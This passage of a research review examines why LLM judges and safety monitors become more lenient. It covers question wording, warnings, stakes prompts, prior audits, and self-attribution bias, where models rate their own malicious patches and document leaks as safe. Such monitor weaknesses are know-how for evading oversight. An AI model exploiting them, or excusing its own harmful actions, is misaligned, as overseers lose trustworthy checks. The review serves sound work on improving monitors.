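| Qwen 2.5 3B | 84.7 | 63.0 | 44.9 | 45.4 | 59.5 | −18.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 59.4 | 80.1 | 34.2 | 91.6 | 66.3 | +0.2 |

Random variation explains few of these contradictions in the best judges. When Hwang and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini the same question three times, its answers disagreed on only 0.8% of items. The prompts also contained instructions to be strict, such as telling the model it was a "rigorous fact checker" or a "strict safety evaluator", but these did not prevent the contradictions.

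A hypothetical monitor can illustrate the effect of a tendency to say "yes". It has the same discrimination as the monitor in the first worked example (d' = 2.12) and a neutral threshold (c = 0), so it flags 86% of flawed items and 14% of sound ones. In this example, the tendency to say "yes" moves the threshold by 0.3 in favour of whichever verdict "yes" stands for.

With the prompt "Is this flawed?", a "yes" flags the item. The criterion falls to −0.3, and the monitor flags 91% of flawed items and 22% of sound ones. With "Is this free of flaws?", a "yes" passes the item. The criterion rises to +0.3, and those rates drop to 78% and 9%. The second wording raises the miss rate from 9% to 22% without affecting discrimination. For about 14% of items, the evidence falls between the two thresholds, and the monitor answers "yes" to both questions.

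A monitor that leans toward "no" is more lenient when asked "Is this flawed?" All four OpenAI judges leaned that way, while all four Llama judges leaned toward "yes". The published rates imply that when GPT-5 contradicted itself, it answered "no" to both questions about four-fifths of the time, and that Llama 3.3 70B answered "yes" to both in about the same share of its contradictions.

In one case, GPT-5 contradicted itself about a response to a request for a plan to steal from a charity. Asked whether the response gave actionable guidance, GPT-5 answered no, because the response was too vague. Asked whether the response avoided giving actionable guidance, it also answered no, because the response described a specific tactic. A monitor given only the first question would have let the response through.

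But a leaning toward "yes" or "no" may not carry over to another task. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) gave five models nine classification tasks based on legal documents. He compared a choice between two labels, such as "Valid" or "Void", with a yes-or-no question about the first label. In English, the yes-or-no form increased answers favouring the second label, now expressed as "no", by 31% to 203%. When the question asked whether the model disagreed, four of the five models still said "no" more often, even though "no" now meant the opposite.

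Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, which leaned toward "no" in Braun's tests and toward "yes" in Hwang and colleagues'. The studies used different material and different comparisons, and Braun asked for one-word answers while Hwang and colleagues let the judges reason first. Braun also found no consistent pattern in German or Polish. A developer therefore can't tell from the model's name which question is more lenient, and would have to measure it on the monitor's own task. Asking both questions, a remedy discussed later, at least shows which items get a different verdict when the wording changes.

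Smaller changes in wording also affect verdicts. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of 880 items, compares a judge's verdicts when the same request is worded differently, accounting for how often the judge agrees with itself when the wording is repeated. Rewording reduced agreement on all four of its tasks across 25 judges. An experiment that compares one strict sentence with one neutral sentence may therefore measure the effect of those particular sentences as well as the effect of strictness.

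### Warnings that add bias

Judges that compare two responses often favour the one in a particular position. A common remedy is to tell them not to, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still recommends it. Padolsey's *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* describes how the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, tested such a warning on 2025 models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. When the options were labelled in the style of (A) and (B), telling the models to "avoid any position biases" increased their preference for the second option by more than 5 percentage points.

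The same warning had different effects with other labels. In one set-up, adding it made the judges' choices less balanced, and they chose option A only 26.6% of the time. Padolsey doesn't establish a cause. The judges may have corrected for a preference for the first option that they didn't have, since the tests generally found a preference for the second, but this is a guess. The post also gives averages across models without margins of error.

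Newer tests suggest that warnings usually help. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, warned three judges about each of seven biases, using 500 examples for each bias. Performance improved over the ordinary prompt in 13 of the 21 judge-bias combinations, fell in 7 and stayed the same in 1.

The warning improved accuracy most on authority bias, where a wrong answer came with fabricated citations and scholarly language. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy rose from 78.8% to 90.6%, and Gemma 4 26B's from 51.0% to 74.8%. Mehta's instruction seemed to strengthen this kind of cue.

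The losses were small, and the largest was on position bias. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same verdict in both orders 87.4% of the time without the warning and 85.6% with it. That difference may be due to chance, and the other two judges became more consistent. A warning about attractive formatting reduced accuracy for all three judges by 0.4 to 0.8 points. Warnings can make judges worse, but they helped these judges much more than they hurt them.

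Brown and colleagues found a similar result with a warning against false expert notes. Without the warning, the false notes overturned 18% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct verdicts. The rate fell to 5% when the researchers told the judge that any earlier review might be unreliable or adversarial and that it should reach its own conclusion from the evidence. The warning also made correct notes less helpful, so they corrected only 12% of the judge's wrong verdicts instead of 30%. Brown and colleagues wrote the warning knowing which cue it had to counter, so a more general one would probably work less well.

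These warnings told the judge to discount the cue, whereas Mehta's instruction told the model to report the cue and decide what to do with it. Both kinds of prompt drew attention to the cue, so this difference in wording may explain the opposite results better than salience does. This is a conjecture, since nobody has compared the two wordings on the same items.

Telling a judge to look harder may not protect it from being misled. In Brown and colleagues' experiments, the two Claude judges were more likely to give in to a false note in runs where they investigated longer (correlations of 0.21 and 0.23). Difficult cases probably take longer and produce verdicts that are easier to overturn, so this doesn't show that investigating caused the errors, but it does mean a longer investigation isn't evidence of a more independent verdict.

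Position bias also differs from leniency, because a monitor that judges a single item has no second option to favour. Padolsey's result is still relevant, since it shows that a warning can push a judge past the neutral point. A warning against needless flags could likewise make a monitor too lenient, but none of these studies tested such a warning.

### Telling the judge what is at stake

Developers may tell a monitor how much depends on its check, hoping to make it more careful. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) found that information about the consequences could make judges more lenient. This experiment is closer to monitoring than the others in this section because the judges labelled each response "safe" or "unsafe". Each judge assessed the same responses with and without the added information.

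The 1,520 responses came in four types: correct ones, subtly harmful or misleading ones, refusals, and overtly harmful ones. The baseline system prompt described the judge only as a helpful AI assistant. Three other prompts described the purpose of the evaluation and the consequences of the scores. In one, models with consistently low scores would be retrained; in another, they would be permanently removed from use; and in the third, models with consistently high scores would be deployed to millions of users. Three judges scored every response under all four prompts, for a total of 18,240 judgments.

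The effects were usually largest on the subtly harmful responses. The table shows the results for HarmBench, a set of requests for harmful content. H is the share of subtly harmful responses that the judge flagged, F is the share of correct responses that it flagged, and d' and c are calculated from H and F using the earlier formulas.

| Judge | Consequence in the prompt | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
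| Qwen2.5-72B | None | 38.7% | 10.0% | 0.99 | +0.78 |
| | Retraining | 32.7% | 7.3% | 1.01 | +0.95 |
| | Removal | 33.3% | 7.3% | 1.02 | +0.94 |
| | Deployment | 34.7% | 7.3% | 1.06 | +0.92 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | None | 33.1% | 9.4% | 0.88 | +0.88 |
| | Retraining | 26.0% | 6.0% | 0.91 | +1.10 |
| | Removal | 30.8% | 5.5% | 1.10 | +1.05 |
| | Deployment | 23.3% | 8.1% | 0.67 | +1.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | None | 38.7% | 14.0% | 0.79 | +0.68 |
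| | Retraining | 32.7% | 12.0% | 0.73 | +0.81 |
| | Removal | 33.3% | 13.3% | 0.68 | +0.77 |
| | Deployment | 31.3% | 15.4% | 0.53 | +0.75 |

The criterion rose in all nine comparisons with the baseline, so every added consequence made the judges more lenient. Discrimination (d') rose in some cases and fell in others. With about 150 responses of each type, each d' has a standard error of roughly 0.17, so most of those changes are probably noise, and the main effect on this benchmark looks like a shift in threshold.

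The headline figure of 9.8 points is DeepSeek-R1's fall from 33.1% to 23.3% when the prompt said high scores would lead to deployment. The abstract wrongly attributes it to telling judges that low scores would lead to retraining or decommissioning. On HarmBench, the largest fall was 7.1 points with the retraining prompt and 5.3 with the removal prompt.

The effect also depended on the benchmark. Across all judges, prompts and response types on HarmBench, the judges became more lenient in 30 of 36 comparisons and stricter in 3. On WildGuard, a set of adversarial requests, they became more lenient in 16, stricter in 13 and did not change in 7. Most of the leniency on WildGuard came from DeepSeek-V3, while Qwen2.5-72B flagged slightly more of the subtly harmful responses with two of the three prompts.

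Results on MT-Bench, a set of ordinary questions, were mixed in a different way. With the deployment prompt, the share of incorrect answers that DeepSeek-V3 flagged fell from 73.8% to 61.3%, a larger drop than the headline figure. But with the removal prompt, the share of refusals it flagged rose from 55.0% to 66.3%. "Unsafe" is an odd label for a wrong answer or a needless refusal, so these figures are probably weak evidence about safety monitoring.

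Gupta and colleagues didn't include a comparison prompt with a neutral sentence of similar length. That matters because even a plain restatement of the task can change a judge's verdicts, though in Mazaheri and Mazaheri's screen it made the model stricter. The removal prompt also called the evaluation "a critical safety audit", a phrase a developer might add to make a judge stricter. The phrase appeared only with the threat of removal, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

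The cause of the leniency is unknown. Gupta and colleagues had expected the deployment prompt to make judges stricter, because it promised a reward for high scores while the other two prompts threatened a penalty for low ones. They speculate that training for helpfulness has taught models to avoid conflict in any high-stakes evaluation. A simpler possibility is that describing the future of the model being judged shifts the judge's attention from the response to that model. Neither explanation has been tested. The result is evidence against the idea that these judges estimated the harm of missing a flaw and adjusted their threshold accordingly, since a miss would do more harm if the model were about to reach millions of people.

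Gupta and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning did not mention the consequences in any of 4,560 judgments. They searched the reasoning for a list of words and phrases that included "consequence" and "production". Those words should turn up by chance across thousands of discussions of harmful requests, so a count of zero suggests that the search may not have worked properly.

There is better evidence that judges can respond to a cue without mentioning it. In *The Silent Judge*, two models favoured responses labelled as new or as written by an expert, but their justifications almost never mentioned the labels and instead cited the quality of the content. A developer who reads only a monitor's reasoning could therefore miss an effect of the prompt. Comparing the monitor's verdicts on the same items under different prompts would reveal it.

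## Leniency after a monitor has already completed a check

A monitor's verdict can change even when its instructions stay the same, because the earlier conversation is also part of its input. This matters for pipelines that review many items in one conversation to save money, or that ask a model to repair what it has just flagged. Mazaheri and Mazaheri found that completing an audit and repair made all three models they analysed more lenient toward the next item, although one of the two models they had screened out became stricter.

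### An audit and repair before the next item

The monitor checked the mathematical solutions described earlier, which come from a collection called ProcessBench. It had to say whether a solution contained an error, identify the first faulty step, and give up to 40 words of evidence. Mazaheri and Mazaheri turned off the models' reasoning so that every condition allowed the same amount of output, and they collected eight verdicts on each solution.

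In the main condition, the current task followed an exchange in which the model had audited a solution to a different problem, been told "Now produce the corrected solution", and replied. Each model produced 50 of these exchanges in advance, and the researchers reused them throughout. The current task had exactly the same text with and without the earlier exchange, so its wording can't explain a change in the verdict.

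The comparison condition contained a filler exchange of matching length, in which the model paraphrased a different problem without solving it. The exchange included no mention of errors, correctness or review.

The audit and repair led to fewer false alarms than the filler on 465 correct solutions, lowering the rate by 4.00 percentage points on Qwen3.6-27B, 3.59 on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 8.83 on Ministral-3-14B. Mazaheri and Mazaheri repeated the test with five wordings of the audit request. False alarms fell in all 15 combinations of model and wording, by 2.8 to 11.5 points, or 9% to 25% of the rate with the filler. The filler itself raised false alarms by 1.58 points on Qwen3.6-27B and had no detectable effect on the other two models.

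The 15 results share three models, one set of solutions and the same earlier exchanges, so they are not independent replications. They still show that the effect doesn't depend on a particular phrasing of the request. The margins of error also account for the reuse of the 50 exchanges, so the main result probably holds for these three models.

### A higher threshold, and when it helped

Mazaheri and Mazaheri ran the same conditions on faulty solutions to see whether the model's threshold or its discrimination had changed. The table compares a condition with no earlier conversation to one where the model's own earlier turns contain an audit and repair. The values for discrimination (d') and threshold (c) follow from the published rates.

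| Monitor | Earlier conversation | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 0.908 | 0.185 | 2.23 | −0.22 |
| | Audit and repair | 0.905 | 0.157 | 2.32 | −0.15 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | None | 0.901 | 0.232 | 2.02 | −0.28 |
| | Audit and repair | 0.885 | 0.197 | 2.05 | −0.17 |
| Ministral-3-14B | None | 0.969 | 0.691 | 1.37 | −1.18 |
| | Audit and repair | 0.957 | 0.626 | 1.40 | −1.02 |

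For Ministral with no earlier conversation, z(0.969) is 1.87 and z(0.691) is 0.50, so d' is 1.37 and c is −1.18. After the audit and repair, the z-scores are 1.72 and 0.32, so d' is 1.40 and c is −1.02. The threshold (c) rose by 0.16, while discrimination (d') barely changed.

The criterion c rose in all 15 combinations of model and wording, and the rise remained significant after correction for multiple tests in 13. Discrimination, d', rose in 13 of the 15, but none of its changes remained significant after correction. Since d' is harder to measure than c, the audit may still have improved discrimination slightly. The baseline in these comparisons is a monitor with no earlier conversation, rather than one given the filler. This probably understates the shift on Qwen3.6-27B, where the filler made the monitor stricter.

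The lenient shift improved balanced accuracy, which is the average of the detection rate and the share of sound items that the monitor passes. On Ministral it rose by 2.6 points from about 64%. To see why, write Φ for the normal distribution function, which turns a z-score back into a proportion. Then:

balanced accuracy = [Φ(d'/2 − c) + Φ(d'/2 + c)] / 2

For a given d', this is highest when c is zero. Ministral's c started far below zero and it flagged 69% of correct solutions, so a higher threshold removed many more false alarms than it added misses. The two Qwen models' c values also started below zero, but closer to it, and they gained less.

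With reasoning switched on, the two Qwen models made far fewer false alarms even before the audit and repair (6.3% and 5.9%). The audit and repair still lowered the rate by 1.30 and 1.10 points compared with the filler, about the same proportion as before. The criterion rose by 0.09 and 0.06 compared with no earlier conversation, and d' did not change. Unlike before, balanced accuracy did not rise, probably because reasoning had already brought the threshold close to neutral. At a false-alarm rate of 6.3%, c is zero when the detection rate is 93.7%. Near that point, a small shift adds about as many misses as it removes false alarms when the two classes are equally common.

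Balanced accuracy counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, but a developer may consider one worse. In the table, with equal numbers of flawed and sound items, Ministral avoided about five false alarms for each extra miss, Qwen3.6-27B about nine, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B about two. If a miss does three times as much harm as a false alarm, the shift toward leniency is good for the first two monitors and bad for the third. Ministral's miss rate also rose from 3.1% to 4.3%, a relative increase of more than a third that is easy to overlook because its detection rate changed little.

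Calling the shift beneficial also assumes that the false alarms were really false. One of the researchers checked 50 of the flags that Ministral had raised with no earlier conversation. In 41 cases (82%) the flag was wrong, and in 8 a stricter reader could have defended it. In the remaining case the annotators had probably missed a real error. In one of the wrong flags, Ministral described a multiplication as correct but then criticized how the solution handled the units.

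The defensible flags were mostly complaints about logic, and the researcher found none among 21 complaints about arithmetic or algebra. Arithmetic and algebra complaints made up about 42% of Ministral's false alarms but accounted for 97% of the reduction in false alarms after the audit and repair. This suggests that leniency mainly removed worthless flags. But the evidence is one person's reading of one model's output, and it doesn't show which real errors the monitor stopped reporting.

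### Which part of the earlier exchange matters

When a model audits a solution and then repairs it, the act of checking, the verdict it reached and the repair could each affect its next verdict. Mazaheri and Mazaheri replaced these one at a time. In one variation, the model restated its audit instead of repairing the solution. In another, the earlier solution contained a real error for the model to find and fix. The table gives the change in the false-alarm rate, in percentage points, with the main wording of the request. The number in brackets is how many of the five wordings showed a change that remained significant after statistical correction.

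| What the comparison changes | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Ministral-3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit and repair instead of filler | −4.00 (5) | −3.59 (5) | −8.83 (5) |
| Audit and restatement instead of filler | −3.03 (5) | −0.93 (4) | −3.04 (3) |
| Repair instead of restatement, ordinary audit | −1.31 (3) | −2.35 (5) | −3.13 (2) |
| Repair instead of restatement, faulty solution | −1.46 (4) | −2.84 (4) | +0.22 (0) |
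| Faulty solution instead of ordinary one, both with restatement | −0.36 (0) | −3.34 (1) | −8.96 (5) |
| Faulty solution instead of ordinary one, both with repair | −0.51 (0) | −3.83 (1) | −5.62 (5) |

An audit without a repair made the monitor more lenient, a result that held in 12 of 15 combinations. This is the closest match to the completed-check reading of the hypothesis. Asking for a repair added to the effect in 10 of 15. When the earlier solution was faulty, the repair mattered for the Qwen models but not for Ministral, where finding the error had a much larger effect. No single component explains the leniency in all three models. Mazaheri and Mazaheri don't claim to have found a mechanism.

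A separate test provided evidence against one simple explanation, that a monitor passes work to avoid having to repair it. With no earlier exchange, the researchers told the monitor that it would have to repair the current solution. In one version it had to do so whatever it reported, and in another only if it reported an error. A monitor that avoided work would report fewer errors under the second rule, but Qwen3.6-27B reported more, by 2.8 to 3.2 points across the five wordings.

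The models might simply have repeated the audit's verdict, and the comparison with filler doesn't rule this out. Unlike the filler, which restates a word problem, an audit shows the model a verdict in the same format as the one it is about to give. On the Qwen models, 88% and 86% of the ordinary audits ended with the verdict "correct". The audits of faulty solutions were meant to test whether the models were repeating the verdict.

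### Drift toward earlier verdicts

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026), short for "accumulated message effects on LLM judgments", describes a general form of such repetition. In its account, a model's verdicts drift toward the tone of the messages before them, so the model rejects more after many rejections.

Temkit asked 12 models whether code was ready for production, whether comments were appropriate and whether meals were healthy. Each model judged 63 items, both alone and after 5 to 50 earlier judgements that were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. Temkit reports an average shift of about five percentage points toward "no" across 84,088 calls. On a standardised scale, judgements shifted about twice as much for items on which the model had been uncertain as for the rest. Earlier judgements that were mostly "no" had 1.52 times the effect of those that were mostly "yes", and five earlier judgements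 had about as much effect as fifty.

If this account is right, a prior audit that found an error should make the monitor stricter. Because that audit ended in a negative verdict, the monitor should be more likely to answer "incorrect" next, and it should raise more false alarms than it does after an audit that found nothing.

On Ministral, by contrast, auditing and repairing a faulty solution lowered false alarms by 5.62 points more than an ordinary exchange did, and by 4.05 to 5.90 points more across the five wordings. Ministral's ordinary exchanges showed the same pattern. It had wrongly reported errors in 33 of the 50 correct solutions it audited in advance. After those audits, its false-alarm rate was 10.30 points lower than with no earlier conversation. After the other 17, it was 0.77 points higher, which is indistinguishable from no change. Ministral's own verdicts divide these two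 groups, so the problems may differ in other ways, but the split suggests that on this model the leniency came almost entirely from having reported an error.

The result is less clear on the other models. On Qwen3.6-27B, 37 of the 50 repairs of faulty solutions still ended with the verdict "correct", so the exchange contained verdicts of both kinds. False alarms on that model were about as common as after an ordinary audit. On Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, false alarms fell by a further 3.83 points with the main wording, but by only 0.17 to 1.27 points with the other four wordings. Still, compared with no earlier conversation, audits of faulty solutions lowered false alarms on all three models, by 3.27, 7.30 and 12.09 points, whereas drift toward a negative verdict should have raised them.

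Even on Ministral, the faulty solutions differed from the ordinary ones in verdict and may also have been harder. The experiment is therefore evidence against simple repetition of the earlier verdict, but it doesn't isolate the verdict's effect.

The two papers may also conflict less than they appear to. In a follow-up on code review, Temkit measured the probability that a model's first word was "Yes", meaning the code was ready. For GPT-4.1 Nano, this probability was 0.13 with no history and rose after every history tested, including those made up mostly of "no". Llama 3.2 3B showed the same pattern, starting from 0.14. Both models became more lenient after a history of mostly rejections, just as Ministral did after reporting an error.

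Temkit's main scores for these two models are also hard to interpret as a drift toward "no". On code review, the models shifted by 0.30 and 0.45 after an evenly split history, but a "yes" probability of 0.13 or 0.14 cannot fall that far. Under the paper's formula, a negative score after a mostly negative or evenly split history means fewer "no" answers, but Temkit interprets it as more. The overall average uses the same scores, so the direction of the drift is in doubt until someone rechecks the raw answers. *AMEL* is therefore not strong evidence that earlier rejections make a monitor stricter.

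### Contrast with the earlier item

An earlier case can influence a judge through its verdict and through its facts, and the two may work in opposite directions. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) separated these two effects in seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The models decided borderline requests for refunds, warranty repairs and insurance claims. Before each decision, they saw three past cases that differed from the request in only a few details.

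Changing the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve", with the facts unchanged, raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's approval rate by 39.1 points. Three other models followed the recorded decisions too, but Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.1 Sol showed no such effect.

The facts had the opposite effect. With the decisions removed, the six Claude and GPT models approved fewer requests after seeing cases that clearly deserved approval than after seeing cases that clearly deserved denial. The differences ranged from 13 to 41 points. For example, a guest wanted a refund because the hot water ran out after ten minutes. DeepSeek dismissed the complaint as a minor inconvenience after seeing past cases in which the host had cancelled or the flat had no hot water at all.

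A similar contrast could explain the leniency on Ministral. A sound solution with a slightly awkward step may look fine after one with an obvious mistake. The negative verdict on the earlier solution would make the monitor stricter, while the comparison with that solution would make it more lenient. Which effect is stronger could differ between models.

Another result from Yao and colleagues fits this explanation. When they replaced the near-copies with cases based on a different request, the effect of the recorded decisions on DeepSeek shrank to 6.3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, while the contrast remained at 16.7 points. Mazaheri and Mazaheri's earlier problem was also unrelated to the current one, so contrast should have been the stronger influence there too.

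A weakness of the contrast explanation is that all 50 solutions in Ministral's ordinary exchanges were correct. Ministral was lenient after the ones it had wrongly called faulty, so the contrast would have to be with its own opinion of the earlier solution, which nobody has tested. Yao and colleagues also studied approvals of customer requests, using past decisions that the models had not made.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) found older evidence of contrast in judges in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*. They had four models rate how relevant passages were to a search query. The models usually scored the same passages higher after irrelevant ones than after highly relevant ones. The exception was Llama 2 70B, which showed no difference in one set of longer batches and slightly reversed the pattern in another. All four models are now obsolete, but the pattern resembles the newer one.

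An earlier verdict on the same item has a different effect. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) told eight judges that a text was a revision and gave them a score it had supposedly received before. The score was random but always below the pass mark. Seven of the eight judges rated the text lower than they did without this information, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 5. The judges also saw the attempt number, so the score may not account for the whole effect. A judge has some reason to consider a low score for the same text, whereas a verdict on an unrelated problem is almost no evidence about the next one.

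Repeating a review in the same conversation doesn't seem to produce leniency either. In *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 reported about as many problems per document in a second review (5.5) as in a single review (5.6), but a smaller share of them were real (21.0% against 26.2%). This evidence is weak, since the records don't include the model's raw output and Song excluded one run whose records couldn't be verified.

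### The models in which the effect reversed

The main result also depends on which models are included. Mazaheri and Mazaheri excluded the two Gemma models because they hadn't responded to the added strictness and leniency sentences. They had set this rule before testing any hypothesis, and they still published the results for both models. On Gemma-4-31B, the audit and repair raised false alarms by 1.58 points compared with the filler (95% interval 0.45 to 2.82). On Gemma-4-26B, the change was 0.41 points and could have been zero.

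Of the five models, three became more lenient, one became stricter, and one showed no clear change. The screening was reasonable because the experiment needed a measure that could change, but a developer can't assume that a new monitor would become more lenient, as those three did. All five were open-weight models, and they checked only mathematics. Nobody has run the experiment on a frontier model or on a monitor that reads an agent's actions.

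### When the monitor judges its own earlier action

The work under review can be part of the earlier conversation, as when a coding agent writes a patch and is then asked whether it is safe. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) studies this arrangement in ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It defines self-attribution bias as a model's tendency to judge an action more favourably when the conversation presents it as the model's own.

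The experiments compared three arrangements. In the baseline, the action to be rated appeared in the user's message in a new conversation. In the "previous turn" arrangement, it appeared as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In the "same turn" arrangement, the model produced the action and rated it in a single reply. The actions included patches for real software issues, code that followed malicious instructions hidden in a repository, and emails that leaked confidential documents.

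The clearest results come from the software patches, because tests showed which ones worked. Khullar and colleagues evaluated the ratings by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a fresh conversation, the AUROC was 0.99. It fell to 0.92 when the patch was in GPT-5's previous turn, and to 0.89 when GPT-5 wrote and rated the patch in the same turn.

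If the ratings fit the equal-spread theory, these figures correspond to a d' of about 3.3, 2.0 and 1.7. This large loss of discrimination came mostly from higher ratings for broken patches. Working patches already had high ratings and gained less. Moving the threshold can't reverse this loss, because the monitor's ratings now separate good work from bad less well.

The bias also affected decisions about safety. In one setting, a monitor was five times as likely to approve a patch that implemented a malicious instruction. In the email scenario, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Such reversals were rare, but five to ten times as common as reversals in the other direction.

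Telling the model who wrote the code had no comparable effect. In a fresh conversation, the average ratings of insecure patches usually stayed within half a point on the ten-point scale, whether the prompt attributed the patch to the model itself, another model or nobody. Models also didn't seem to favour their own style. One of the researchers, commenting on the LessWrong version of *Self-Attribution Bias*, reported little sign that models rated their own work more leniently than other models' once the conversation no longer presented it as theirs.

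The bias was strongest when a model had actually produced the action it was rating. Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches with an AUROC of 0.99 even when the conversation presented them as Claude's own. A developer who tests a monitor on a fixed set of patches from another model could therefore miss the problem. Every model showed the bias in some settings but not in all of them, and the AUROC figures describe one model on one type of task.

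### What the two experiments have in common

Two studies, one by Mazaheri and Mazaheri and one by Khullar and colleagues, kept the judged work the same and changed the conversation around it, and most of their monitors became more lenient. Labels had little effect in either study. In Mazaheri and Mazaheri's tests, telling the monitor whether it or another model would repair the work did not detectably change the false-alarm rate in any of the 15 combinations. Reasoning didn't remove the leniency. The proportional drop in false alarms stayed about the same on the two Qwen models, and giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason did not consistently reduce its self-attribution bias.

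After a prior audit, the three monitors needed more evidence to flag an unrelated item, but they could still tell good work from bad about as well as before. When GPT-5 judged its own patch, however, it became worse at telling them apart. Adjusting the threshold could offset the first problem but not the second, while a fresh conversation avoids both.

Self-attribution bias also can't explain the effect of a prior audit, because the current solution in that experiment was never the monitor's own work. The effect of the earlier exchange's position is further evidence against this explanation. Khullar and colleagues found leniency when the judged action was in the model's own turn. Mazaheri and Mazaheri found that position mattered only on Ministral, where false alarms were more common when the earlier audit was in the model's own turn than when it was in the user's.

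Neither experiment tested the effect of telling the monitor to look for flaws. Mazaheri and Mazaheri called the monitor a "careful" auditor in every condition, so their main result can't show whether that word changed the effect of the prior audit. Khullar and colleagues came closest with baseline prompts that told the model to judge "objectively" or "fairly", though asking a model to be fair is different from asking it to be strict. Those prompts changed the ratings only slightly, but the researchers used them only in fresh conversations, where there was no self-attribution bias to correct.

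## Moral licensing in people and in language models

The idea that a strict monitor might become lenient comes from research on people, so its plausibility depends partly on whether people behave this way. Psychologists have two explanations of how a good deed could lead to worse behavior afterward, an effect called moral licensing. Other theories predict moral consistency, in which a good deed makes further good conduct more likely. Large replications since 2014 have mostly failed to find licensing, and the closest experiment on language models found consistency.

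### Credits and credentials

According to the credits explanation, a good deed earns a person some room to misbehave. *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) describes people as having a comfortable level of moral self-regard. A good deed lifts them above that level, and they can then do something bad without thinking of themselves as bad people, even though they still know it is wrong.

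According to the credentials explanation, the good deed changes how people see their next act, so they don't feel that they are doing anything wrong. A manager who has just hired a woman may prefer a man for the next job and see this as a fair judgement of the candidates. Without that record, the manager might worry that the same preference was sexist.

The two explanations predict licensing in different situations. Credentials should work only if both acts concern the same matter and the later one is ambiguous, since a record of fairness to women doesn't make theft look innocent. Credits can carry over from one area to another, so a morning of volunteering could excuse a small theft. Credits should fail when the later act is clearly wrong and directly contradicts the good deed, which would make it plainly hypocritical.

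A monitor acting on moral credits would recognise a flaw but pass it anyway because it had already done its share of careful work, while a monitor with moral credentials would judge a doubtful passage acceptable. At most, these explanations predict leniency toward borderline items. Neither predicts that a monitor would pass an obvious flaw right after a careful audit, because that would be hypocritical in the psychologists' sense.

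One explanation for consistency is self-perception theory, which holds that people infer what they are like from what they have done and then act to match. Effron and Conway suggested in 2015 that thinking about the deed leads to licensing, while thinking about one's moral identity leads to consistency. If that is right, telling a monitor that it is a rigorous auditor should make it stricter, because the prompt describes an identity and mentions no deed.

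### The original experiment

Modern research on licensing began with *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (Monin and Miller, 2001). In the first study, an experimenter approached 202 Princeton undergraduates on campus with an anonymous two-page survey, and 200 completed it. Sixty of them judged whether five statements about "most women" were right or wrong, such as that most women need a man to protect them. Another 59 judged the same statements reworded to be about "some women", which made them harder to reject. The remaining 81 saw no statements.

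Everyone then imagined managing a small cement company that needed someone to visit building sites and bargain with foremen. They rated whether the job suited one gender better, on a scale where 4 meant no difference and 7 meant it suited men much better.

The change of wording worked as intended, with students rejecting an average of 4.15 of the five "most" statements and 2.49 of the "some" statements. Students who had judged the "most" statements then favoured a man slightly more (4.8) than those who had judged the "some" statements (4.3) or none (4.5). The whole effect came from the men, whose averages were 5.1, 4.4 and 4.6, in the same order. The women's were 4.4, 4.3 and 4.4. Monin and Miller had not expected this difference, and suggested that the blatant "most" statements had insulted the women instead of making them feel good about themselves.

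A follow-up is more relevant to monitors because it tested the effect of reading alone, and a monitor only reads its scrutiny instruction. To check whether the men had simply absorbed some sexism from the blatant statements, Monin and Miller had another 39 men read the same statements and rate how ambiguous they were, without saying whether they were right or wrong. Reading alone had no effect on the later preference. With so few men, the test could have missed a small effect, but it suggests that the licence came from rejecting the statements, not from reading them.

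Two further studies extended the result. In one, participants who first had the chance to choose a woman or an African American for a neutral job were more likely to reject a member of the same group for a job stereotyped as male or white. In the other, credentials made people more willing to express a politically incorrect opinion even when their audience didn't know about the credentials, which suggests that people were reassuring themselves as well as others.

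### Evaluators who are told that merit matters

In most licensing experiments, participants do something good, or remember or imagine doing it. In *The Paradox of Meritocracy in Organizations*, Castilla and Benard (2010) changed only what evaluators were told about their organisation, which is much closer to an instruction to look for flaws.

They started from Castilla's earlier study of a large service company that linked pay to performance reviews. Women, ethnic minorities and employees born outside the United States received smaller raises than white men with the same review scores, job and supervisor. But Castilla had data only from after the company introduced the system, so he couldn't tell whether the gap persisted despite the emphasis on merit or because of it.

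Castilla and Benard ran three experiments with a total of 445 people with managerial experience. The participants played managers at an invented company, read performance reviews, and recommended bonuses, promotions and dismissals. The researchers varied the gender of the employees and whether the company's stated core values emphasised merit in evaluation and pay. In all three experiments, when the core values emphasised merit, participants gave a man a larger bonus than an equally qualified woman.

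The result resembles the hypothesis about monitors because a message meant to make evaluators fair made them less fair. But Castilla and Benard measured a gap between two groups of employees, and someone who gives more to men and less to women has not become more lenient overall. A monitor with the equivalent fault would pass flaws in one author's work that it flags in another's, and its overall miss rate might not change. A company's statement about merit also differs from an instruction to look for flaws.

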